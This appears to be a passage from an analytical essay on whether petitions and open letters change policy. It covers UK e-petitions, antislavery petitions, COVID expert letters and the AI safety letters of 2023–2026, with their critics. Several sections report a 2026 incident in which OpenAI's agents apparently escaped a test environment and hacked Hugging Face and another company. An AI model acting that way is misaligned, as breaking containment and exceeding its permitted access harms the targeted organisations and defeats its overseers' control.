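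Showing that a petition changed a decision is much harder. UK Parliament's *The impact of e-petitions* lists eight cases in which petitions "helped lead to change". One is the chef Jamie Oliver's 2015 petition for a sugar tax, which more than 150,000 people signed. The government said it had no plans for such a tax but later introduced one on soft drinks. The Petitions Committee itself said the petition was only part of the campaign that led to the tax.

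In another case, Nicola Thorp petitioned for a law to stop employers requiring women to wear high heels, but got official guidance on the existing law instead. Two of the eight petitions on Parliament's list of successes had only about 46,000 and 13,000 signatures, so a petition can make the list with fewer than 100,000. Parliament chose these examples to show that petitions work, and it does not estimate what the government would have done without the petitions.

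The evidence is stronger for a petition asking for more research into brain tumours. The government gave it a dismissive reply in September 2015. The Petitions Committee then held an inquiry, although the petition had only just passed 10,000 signatures. At a debate in April 2016, a minister accepted that the government needed to do more and announced a working group. The group acknowledged the petition's contribution when it reported in February 2018, and the government announced £45 million for research. The signatures mattered because they prompted a committee to question ministers, which it kept doing for years.

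### What petitioners and parliaments gain from a refusal

Wright asked people who had started Downing Street petitions with at least 500 signatures whether they thought their petitions had succeeded. He interviewed some and sent written questions to others. Most had wanted other things besides a change in policy, such as press coverage, new members for their organisations, access to ministers and proof that other people cared about the issue. The UK Independence Party said its petition had increased its membership by 10%.

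Robert Bain of the Chagos Support Association petitioned the government to drop its appeal against the islanders' right to return home. The government went ahead with the appeal, but Bain still called the petition "a moderate success" because it had attracted attention and shown the strength of support. Another petitioner, Robert Warner, asked for a new public holiday in November and got more than half a million signatures. The government instead created an Armed Forces Day, on a Saturday in summer, but Warner was so pleased by the response that he told his family to put it on his tombstone.

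Wright acknowledges that these petitioners may have defined success broadly to justify their effort. He also cites a survey of people who had petitioned the Scottish Parliament, in which about 77% disagreed that their petition had been a success. The Downing Street petitioners he questioned had done better than most, since about 94% of petitions in Hale and colleagues' sample never reached 500 signatures.

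The government's replies often made disappointed petitioners angrier. Some waited months or years for a reply, and many complained that officials had ignored their arguments. Wright compared the replies and found more than 40 that were at least 95% identical to another reply. Petitioners generally accepted that ministers might say no, but they expected ministers to address their requests.

Parliament also benefited from petitions whose demands it did not meet. It emails signatories links to debates and government replies, so people who had never followed its work can do so easily. Leston-Bandeira reports that readership of the official record rose by more than 300%, and that viewing of debates rose by 900% in Westminster Hall, where most petition debates take place. She argues that petitions also help MPs discover problems and question ministers, and give people a way to express anger.

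A debate can also harm a cause. One petitioner said that supporters became defeatist after a poor debate, and that the cause would have been better off without the petition.

In 2017, nearly two million people signed a petition against a state visit by Donald Trump, but the visit went ahead two years later. Soon after the petition, Leston-Bandeira (2017) argued in *What is the point of petitions in British politics?* that petitions are a good way to raise awareness or show discontent, but that their demands still have to go through the usual political process.

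### Petitions that recruit supporters

American campaigners against slavery kept petitioning Congress after the House of Representatives adopted the "gag rule" in 1836 and began setting their petitions aside without discussion. Congress had received 159 of these petitions over the previous two terms, and it received more than 5,000 in the next one, from 1837 to 1839.

Daniel Carpenter's *Recruitment by Petition* (2016) explains this by what campaigners gained from collecting signatures, whether or not Congress read the petition. The main political parties were each divided over slavery, so party membership revealed little about who might join the movement. Volunteers who took a petition from door to door learned who agreed with them and where those people lived, and could ask them for more help later.

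The campaigners' choices support his explanation. Many wanted to free all enslaved people immediately, but more than three quarters of the petitions from before the gag rule asked Congress to abolish slavery only in Washington, DC. People who would not yet support the whole programme could sign these. Campaigners also sent nearly half the petitions to congressmen who represented other areas, often to John Quincy Adams, who they knew would try to read them aloud despite the rule.

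*When Canvassers Became Activists* (Carpenter and Moore, 2014) examines more than 8,500 antislavery petitions. When women and men circulated the same request in the same places, women collected at least 50% more signatures. Women could not vote, but canvassing taught them to argue in public and organise others. Several important signatories of the Seneca Falls Declaration, an early demand for women's rights, had canvassed against slavery a decade earlier. In a separate sample of abolitionists who remained active after the Civil War, women were four times as likely as men to have been canvassers.

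Canvassing may not have made these women activists, because those who were already determined to change society may have been more likely both to canvass and to join later campaigns. Carpenter and Moore also doubt that online petitions have the same effect, since nobody has to persuade a neighbour in person. The British site makes recruitment even harder because people who start petitions can't see who signed them.

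A list that helps campaigners find supporters can also help opponents find them. In 1661, the English Parliament banned anyone from collecting more than twenty signatures on most political petitions without official approval. Carpenter thinks the authorities feared the organisation behind a long list more than the request itself. He also cites a study of Venezuela that found lower earnings and employment among people who had signed a petition against President Hugo Chávez.

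### Two expert letters about COVID-19

In October 2020, two groups of scientists published open letters with opposing advice about COVID-19. Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, which urged governments to protect the people most at risk while everyone else resumed normal life and built up immunity. The John Snow Memorandum, published in The Lancet about ten days later, called this strategy a "dangerous fallacy" and supported restrictions to suppress the virus.

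Members of the public could sign the declaration, and hundreds of thousands did. Sky News soon found fake doctors among the signatories, including a "Dr Johnny Bananas". The memorandum was open only to scientists and health professionals, and several thousand signed it.

In a 2022 BMJ Open article, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies research quality, compared the original key signatories of the two letters by how many were among the most-cited scientists in their fields and how many Twitter followers they had.

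| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Key signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Among the most-cited in their fields | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Had a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
| Had more than 50,000 followers, November 2021 | 4 | 13 |

The two groups had similar citation records, but the memorandum's signatories were much more visible on Twitter. Ioannidis suggested that this visibility might have made their view seem dominant among scientists. The data cannot show whether it was dominant, because neither list was a representative sample. Citations also don't measure knowledge of epidemics, and the signatories came from 30 fields. Ioannidis had himself criticised lockdowns and published research with Bhattacharya, so he was not a neutral observer.

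The declaration's authors had a smaller Twitter following but quick access to the US government. They met Alex Azar, the US health secretary, the day after they published it. About a week later, a senior official told reporters that the declaration supported what had been President Trump's policy for months. In Kingdon's terms, they had a proposal that suited the political conditions. Officials welcomed the letter, but the meeting doesn't show that it changed their minds.

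Other officials were hostile. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), privately called the authors "fringe" and asked for a quick published rebuttal. Bhattacharya became NIH director in 2025, under the second Trump administration. The declaration had helped make him famous, but his later work and political support could also explain the appointment.

In Britain, Gupta had joined a meeting with the prime minister, Boris Johnson, two weeks before the declaration came out, so she did not need the letter to get access. The government's scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown in September, before either letter existed. England began a second lockdown in November, as the memorandum's signatories would have wanted. Looking only at the dates of the memorandum and the lockdown could easily lead someone to give the memorandum too much credit.

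### From mass petitions to expert letters

The success rates of British petitions are a poor guide to how a letter by prominent experts will fare, because they cover thousands of petitions that hardly anyone signed. The organisers of an expert letter usually have well-known signatories before they publish it.

The growth curves found in petition research don't reliably apply to AI open letters either. About 86% of the names on *Pacing the Frontier* after five days were there at launch, but this may reflect names that organisers collected privately beforehand rather than rapid early growth. The superintelligence statement had only about 11% of its later total on its first day. Publicity and help from other campaign groups can keep a letter growing long after it launches.

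Carpenter's findings about recruitment may apply better to expert letters than to modern British petitions, because organisers of expert letters usually publish the signatories' names. A researcher can search the list for possible collaborators, and an organiser can ask signatories to advise officials or help write a more detailed proposal. But some signatories already know ministers or company heads, so they gain less from access to powerful people than many of the petitioners Wright questioned did.

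The brain tumour petition succeeded after a committee followed it up for years. An open letter has no such committee, so unless an official takes up the issue, the organisers or signatories have to keep pressing for an answer themselves.

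## What happened after the AI letters

No AI company announced a pause in response to the pause letter. On 10 May 2023, six weeks after the letter became public, Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model. Six days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to start within six months. The letter may not have been the reason. Altman had complained in April that it lacked technical nuance, and GPT-4 was only two months old, so OpenAI may not have been ready to train its successor.

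Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told AIM that any company that paused would have lost ground to less ethical competitors. He concluded that nobody could rely on the companies to stop voluntarily, and suggested building "a pause button" in case AI began to look much more dangerous. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* later asked for something very similar.

### Attention and official responses in 2023

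News coverage of AI was already growing quickly when the pause letter appeared. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The monthly average on the sampled websites rose from 132 articles to 842. Some outlets had barely covered AI before the release. For example, only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the six months before it.

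The letter came out about four months into the second period, so it can explain only part of the increase, and a monthly average can't show how much. A daily count would help, but it would still mix articles about the letter with articles about GPT-4, which OpenAI released eight days before the letter's date.

According to the Future of Life Institute, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, responded to the letter by urging governments to move faster on UNESCO's principles for AI ethics. Member states had adopted those principles in 2021, so the letter was a chance for UNESCO to promote an existing policy.

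In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act answered the pause letter with an open letter of their own. Like many of the pause letter's signatories, they endorsed only part of it. They agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and called for a global summit, but distanced themselves from the letter's more alarmist statements.

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers were already arguing about how it should cover systems like ChatGPT. In June 2023, the Parliament voted for new duties on companies that build large general-purpose models, but not for a pause. The twelve members' letter shows that they had read the Future of Life Institute's letter, but they might have written equally strong rules without it.

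Senators also asked about the pause letter's proposed moratorium at the hearing where Altman spoke. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was another of the three witnesses. Congress did not impose a moratorium.

The institute's list of early reactions includes at least one that the letter probably did not cause. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new GPT models. A legal complaint usually takes more than a few days to write, so the center had probably started before the letter came out.

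The pause letter's influence on President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is harder to judge. The order required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, and the letter had called for governments to track large pools of computing power. But the order did not cite the letter, and researchers had suggested such tracking before. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

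Signatories mostly judged the letter by the attention it got. Olle Häggström told AIM that they had put safety and risk "on the public agenda", and he counted the interview as a sign of success. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, thought that politicians could now discuss AI's harms without seeming eccentric. Both were probably right that the debate had changed, but neither tried to separate the letter's influence from ChatGPT's. A debate also does not achieve what Osborne had signed for, which was democratic control over a technology that big companies governed alone.

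### A sentence that officials quoted

The *Statement on AI Risk* did not call for a specific policy, so nobody can say whether governments complied. But they did notice it. TIME called it the most unified statement yet on existential risk by the heads of AI companies and other experts. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war.

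Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm.

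Quotations are better evidence of influence than dates, because they prove that a politician's staff knew the text and found it useful. But politicians also quote experts to support decisions they have already made. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, only eight days after the statement, which is little time to conceive of an international meeting. On 24 May, he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of their conversation already mentioned existential threats. All three men signed the statement the following week. They may have influenced Sunak more at that meeting than by signing.

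There is even less reason to credit the pause letter with the summit. Its signatories had wanted companies to stop training the most advanced models, but the governments at Bletchley Park agreed to study and test new models while companies kept building them.

### Public opinion before and after

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. In December 2022, 38% were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 52% by the summer of 2023 and stayed at about half in 2024 and 2025. The pause letter and the *Statement on AI Risk* were both published during the increase, but GPT-4 was also released then, and ChatGPT was still new to most people.

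In early April 2023, the polling company YouGov found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. But the question first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, and no earlier poll had asked the same thing. The result may therefore show how people react to hearing about the letter rather than whether the letter had changed public opinion. YouGov could have tested this by leaving the technology leaders out of the question for a random half of respondents.

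The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults before it published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The poll supports the institute's claim that its position was popular, but the interviews took place too early to measure any effect of the statement.

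No government has adopted the prohibition that the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for. Searching official documents for the statement's central term could suggest otherwise, because in September 2026 the White House said that the United States and China had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that this was just President Trump's new name for the technology. The Chinese state news agency continued to write "artificial intelligence" in its English report, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

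### The economists and the defenders of open models

The economists who signed *We Must Act Now* set no deadline and named no law, so it is unclear what would meet their demands. The first result was an argument among economists. Axios quotes John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, who was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine's development and thought that those who steered nuclear power had "destroyed it". But Daron Acemoglu insisted that steering AI "must be a first priority". Cochrane's objection suggests that the letter drew attention to a real dispute despite its vague text.

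The signatories of the open-weights letter, by contrast, wanted policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", so they could succeed without any visible change in policy. In August 2026, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued against creating a regulator for AI. According to Fortune (2026), he called such a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and said frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". The companies behind the letter would have welcomed this. But The Next Web notes that the Trump administration had long argued against international AI governance, so the letter isn't needed to explain Sacks's view.

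Four days later, employees published a rival appeal to officials, *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the two sides as fearing different dangers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and his allies feared that dangerous capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Because the two campaigns pushed in opposite directions, a lack of policy change doesn't prove that either had no influence.

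### *Pacing the Frontier* and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* on the day it came out. OpenAI said that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for tools to pace AI. CNN reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

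In June, both companies had already called for the ability to slow development, so the employees had not won them over. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. These remarks come from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which also gives a chronology of the preceding months. Some of the other events come from Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* and Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

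| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its Claude Mythos model can find and exploit long-hidden security flaws |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| June | OpenAI calls for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company |
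| 23 July | Members of Congress propose two AI safety bills in response |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |

The Hugging Face breach is the most obvious rival explanation for whatever happened after the letter. It was a concrete failure that politicians could easily understand, and it already had Washington's attention. By 23 July, officials had briefed Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser. That day, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models.

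Lieu later linked the letter to his bill, but the bill came out five days before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it. Before OpenAI disclosed the breach, Senator Mark Warner had already proposed sending the most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing, so the breach doesn't explain every proposal either.

The government had also begun to restrict new models well before the breach. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials were worried about its capabilities. In early August, the White House announced it had finished a framework for vetting frontier models. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July. The letter refers to work "already underway" on monitoring new models, so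 its signatories did not claim to have started it.

After the letter, Trump raised the possibility of further controls on AI. Semafor mentions both the breach and the calls from industry as background, and gives no reason to think the letter mattered more. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, which is the closest any company came to a pause after one of these letters.

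Two other members of Congress also explicitly used the letter. Josh Gottheimer's statement of 4 August begins with the models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped their tests and hacked real organisations. He says these incidents show the need for mandatory rules, and that this is why he supports the letter. By his account, the breaches persuaded him, and the letter gave him a respectable position to support.

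Later in August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to pause AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Sanders quoted the employees' warning that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and said the companies' own top scientists had called for a pause button. He also cited the breach, the first use of AI to create new viruses, and the companies' past promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. He threatened that senators would act if the companies did not.

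The employees gave Sanders testimony from inside the companies he was criticising, which the breach could not provide. But he used it to support an immediate pause, which the letter did not ask for.

Some people who follow AI closely thought the letter had improved the world's prospects. Daniel Kokotajlo raised his estimate of how likely people were to choose a safer course, largely because of the letter and partly because of other evidence from the previous two months. Mowshowitz became more hopeful because of the letter's likely impact and because it revealed how much support existed. Only the impact would be an effect of the letter, so if the support already existed, the letter could be excellent news without having changed anything yet.

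### The chief executives' appeal in September

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay whose title, "We Must Pace the Frontier", echoed the employees' letter. He went further than the employees by calling on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. He also asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety, and promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with his concerns, and Altman said OpenAI would match the promise, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

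This was the clearest change in what the companies were willing to say after the letter, but again the letter was not the only recent event. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned a few days earlier with a public warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives".

The government's reaction was mostly hostile. Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the alarm and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also quotes Sacks, who told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their models scared them, but to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He suspected they were worried about liability for cyberattacks.

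ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse". It also quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who wanted Congress to act and pointed out that the chief executives had now acknowledged the need to slow down. Prominent signatories can evidently make officials more suspicious as well as more attentive.

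The two parties' leaders reacted to the same appeal in opposite ways. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive, and thinks major AI safety laws are unlikely before a serious incident. By then, the subject of pacing AI had reached the president, the vice president and House leaders, but the administration had not agreed to build the tools the employees wanted.

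### The US–China dialogue and the Paris Call

Less than two weeks after Trump dismissed the chief executives' appeal, his government agreed with China to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This agreement is closer to the employees' request, since they had asked for an international effort and many people doubted that China would join one.

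But neither a dialogue nor a hotline is a tool for slowing AI development. Berkowitz notes that the two governments had not explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what they would tell each other. Xinhua reported that the "next round" of the dialogue would take place in November, which suggests the talks had already begun. Both governments presented the agreement as a result of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that they also agreed to improve communication between their armed forces. The AI channel may have come more from a general wish to prevent a crisis than from anything AI researchers had signed.

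In November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a kind of open letter signed by governments and companies rather than individuals. The version on the Dutch government's website, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *Pacing the Frontier* makes a similar argument, but the argument is too common to show whether Macron's staff took it from there.

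Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. They promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the call was too weak. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

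The Paris Call only partly matches the employees' letter. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both texts, and a shutdown mechanism is one thing a system for pacing AI might need. But the United States, whose help the employees had asked for, did not sign the Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Macron had also been pursuing his own priorities. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that, after talks with about 50 participants, he called for public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts and accountability for developers.

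### Separating a letter from the events around it

Organisers tend to publish when people are already paying attention, so a letter often appears around the same time as a dramatic event. The event can also lead to the letter. Employees who might have ignored *Pacing the Frontier* in June may have signed it in July because of the Hugging Face breach. In that case, the breach could have influenced officials partly through the letter, and the two would not be independent causes.

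A letter's effect on news coverage is easy to mismeasure. In this invented example, newspapers publish 40 articles a day about AI safety in early July. The number jumps to 200 after the breach, then falls to 90 by the day before the letter. On the day of the letter it rises to 130, when it would otherwise have fallen to 80. The letter therefore adds 50 articles that day, but a comparison with the day before would give 40, and a comparison with early July would give 90.

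| Comparison | Articles credited to the letter |
|---|---|
| With early July | 90 |
| With the day before | 40 |
| With what would have happened without the letter | 50 |

The first comparison attributes the breach's effect to the letter, and the second doesn't account for interest already fading. Only the third measures the letter's effect, but it depends on a number that nobody can observe. Researchers could estimate that number from how quickly newspapers lost interest in similar breaches, preferably using hourly data, since the letter and the breach were a week apart.

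The content of a policy proposal can be better evidence of what prompted it than its date. The breach raised questions about containing and testing AI agents, which both of the 23 July bills addressed. The letter was about automated AI research and international tools for pacing it. If Congress later added such tools to one of the bills, the letter would be a more plausible cause than the breach alone. But the amendment might equally have come from Anthropic's appeal in June or Altman's conversations at the White House. Even the word "pace" would be uncertain evidence of the letter's influence, because OpenAI helped to choose it.

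Comparing successive drafts would help to settle this, especially if staff could say why they had changed a clause. Outsiders can't do that for the White House framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration planned to share the details only with selected companies. Officials could therefore also keep secret any changes they made because of the letter in the draft's last few days.

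Researchers could also compare issues that had a letter with issues that did not. Sanders was alarmed by both the breach and AI-designed viruses, but *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention the viruses. If Congress moved just as fast on viruses as on automated research, the letter would deserve less credit. The comparison would be imperfect, because a new virus may frighten officials enough to act without a letter.

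In 2017, the Future of Life Institute published the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles for developing AI, which thousands of people signed. California's legislature endorsed the principles the following year in a resolution that created no legal duties. This older letter's influence is unusually clear, because there had been no recent shock like GPT-4 or the Hugging Face breach, and legislators had little reason to bring up that particular list unless somebody had shown it to them.

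## The criticism that open letters serve publicity more than policy

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles without requiring anyone to follow them. Critics of open letters would call this typical, since they expect letters to produce headlines and polite statements but no rules. Many also think the publicity does harm by advertising AI, distracting people from the damage AI is already doing, helping the companies that employ the signatories, and letting people feel they have done their part by signing. Some of these charges have much better evidence than others.

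### Exaggerating what AI can do

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, accused the pause letter of hype as soon as it came out. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, they agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were three of the main risks of AI. But they thought the letter described a speculative version of each and left out the version already hurting people.

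| Risk | The letter's version | Kapoor and Narayanan's version |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Machines flood the world with propaganda | People trust false answers. CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted by an automated tool |
| Work | Machines take all the jobs | Companies use artists' work without paying, and workers earn under $2 an hour filtering toxic text |
| Safety | Humanity loses control of civilisation | Attackers trick chatbots into leaking personal data or doing damage |

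Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that also exaggerates its power. For example, the letter said that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 as evidence. They replied that high scores on exams designed for people reveal little about how useful a model is in the real world. They thought such claims helped OpenAI by making its products seem almost magical, and that fear of propaganda gave companies an excuse to keep their models secret.

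The Future of Life Institute replied that it might be wrong about how soon AGI would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. This reply defends the warning but doesn't address the complaint about who profits from it, because a true warning can still be good advertising. A report that a sports car is dangerously fast, for example, may attract buyers.

AI's later progress has supported the letter's view of its capabilities more than Kapoor and Narayanan's. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI writes that in four years AI has gone from understanding language to "superhuman feats of software engineering" and mathematical breakthroughs. Jain has a commercial interest in this claim because OpenAI sells AI, but mathematicians can check proofs independently.

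Kapoor and Narayanan were right to worry about security. They warned in 2023 that AI systems connected to real applications could take harmful actions, and the Hugging Face breach was a security failure of roughly this kind. But they expected the danger to come from people hacking the systems. OpenAI's agents broke out by themselves, which is closer to the loss of control that the letter's drafters feared.

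The pause letter also seems unlikely to have been meant as advertising, because it called for the companies it supposedly promoted to stop building their next product. The criticism fits the *Statement on AI Risk* better, because that statement contained no demands on the company heads who signed it and implied that their technology was as consequential as nuclear weapons.

The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) similarly argues that talk of all-powerful machines encourages investment, makes countries compete to develop AI and weakens the case for regulation. The last claim is doubtful, since politicians often cite the same dangers when they propose new rules. *Big bang, low bar*, a published reply, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

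Some researchers complained that the pause letter had used their work to support claims they disagreed with. The letter cited 12 pieces of research, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports objections from four of the researchers cited. One was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had co-written a paper on how AI already in use could make climate change or nuclear war more dangerous. She said, "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks."

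Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation means only that the cited researchers support that sentence. The rule is reasonable, but the letter may have broken it in Dori-Hacohen's case. According to Reuters, the sentence with the citations was about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", but she argued that the danger did not depend on such systems. The cited researchers were also worse off than partial endorsers, who at least chose to lend their names. But Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter also cited, stood by its contents.

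### Distracting people from present harms

Three of the researchers who complained had co-written the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the risks of large language models. Within days of the pause letter, they and a fourth author published a reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They said they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these.

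In their March 2023 reply to the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wanted people to pay attention to exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and the growing power of a few companies. They argued that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" makes AI itself seem responsible for harm, when the people who build and use it are responsible. They called for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted people harmed by AI, such as gig workers and migrants, to have a say, rather than leaving decisions to technology executives or academics alone.

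Others made the same argument about government. The AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* quotes the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, as saying that focusing on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". When the *Statement on AI Risk* came out two months later, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from the people who control it.

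Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people worry less about AI's present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

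Participants then judged whether AI could cause a particular harm, how likely the harm was in the next ten years, and how serious it would be. The first experiment involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second involved 3,000 people in Britain and America in May, and the third involved 4,800 Americans in June.

If existential warnings distract people from immediate harms, those who read the warnings should rate these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how the two groups' ratings differed.

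| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
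| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance.

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to what critics feared, although only one of those six is significant. The seventh, the impact rating in the second experiment, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The existential headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

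These results are good evidence that one warning about extinction doesn't make readers care less about biased algorithms. But a person can rate both dangers highly without choosing between them, while editors have limited pages and legislatures have limited hearings. The experiments also compared existential headlines with no headlines, but the critics mainly worry that such headlines replace stories about present harms.

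Suppose a parliamentary committee holds six hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If a letter prompts it to hold twelve, with five about catastrophe, present harms get seven hearings. That is one more than before, although their share falls to 58%. If the committee has time for only six and gives three to catastrophe, hearings on present harms fall by half. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show which outcome is more common. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that their findings leave open how existential warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

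A better test of whether open letters draw attention away from present harms would be to count hearings, grants and enforcement cases before and after a letter, allowing for events like the release of GPT-4. The organiser's own work is easier to check. The Future of Life Institute announced in March 2026 that it would help Florida's state agencies train crisis counsellors and set up a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Its concern about catastrophe has evidently not stopped it from working on present harms, though this doesn't show how legislators divide their time.

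### Serving the signatories' companies

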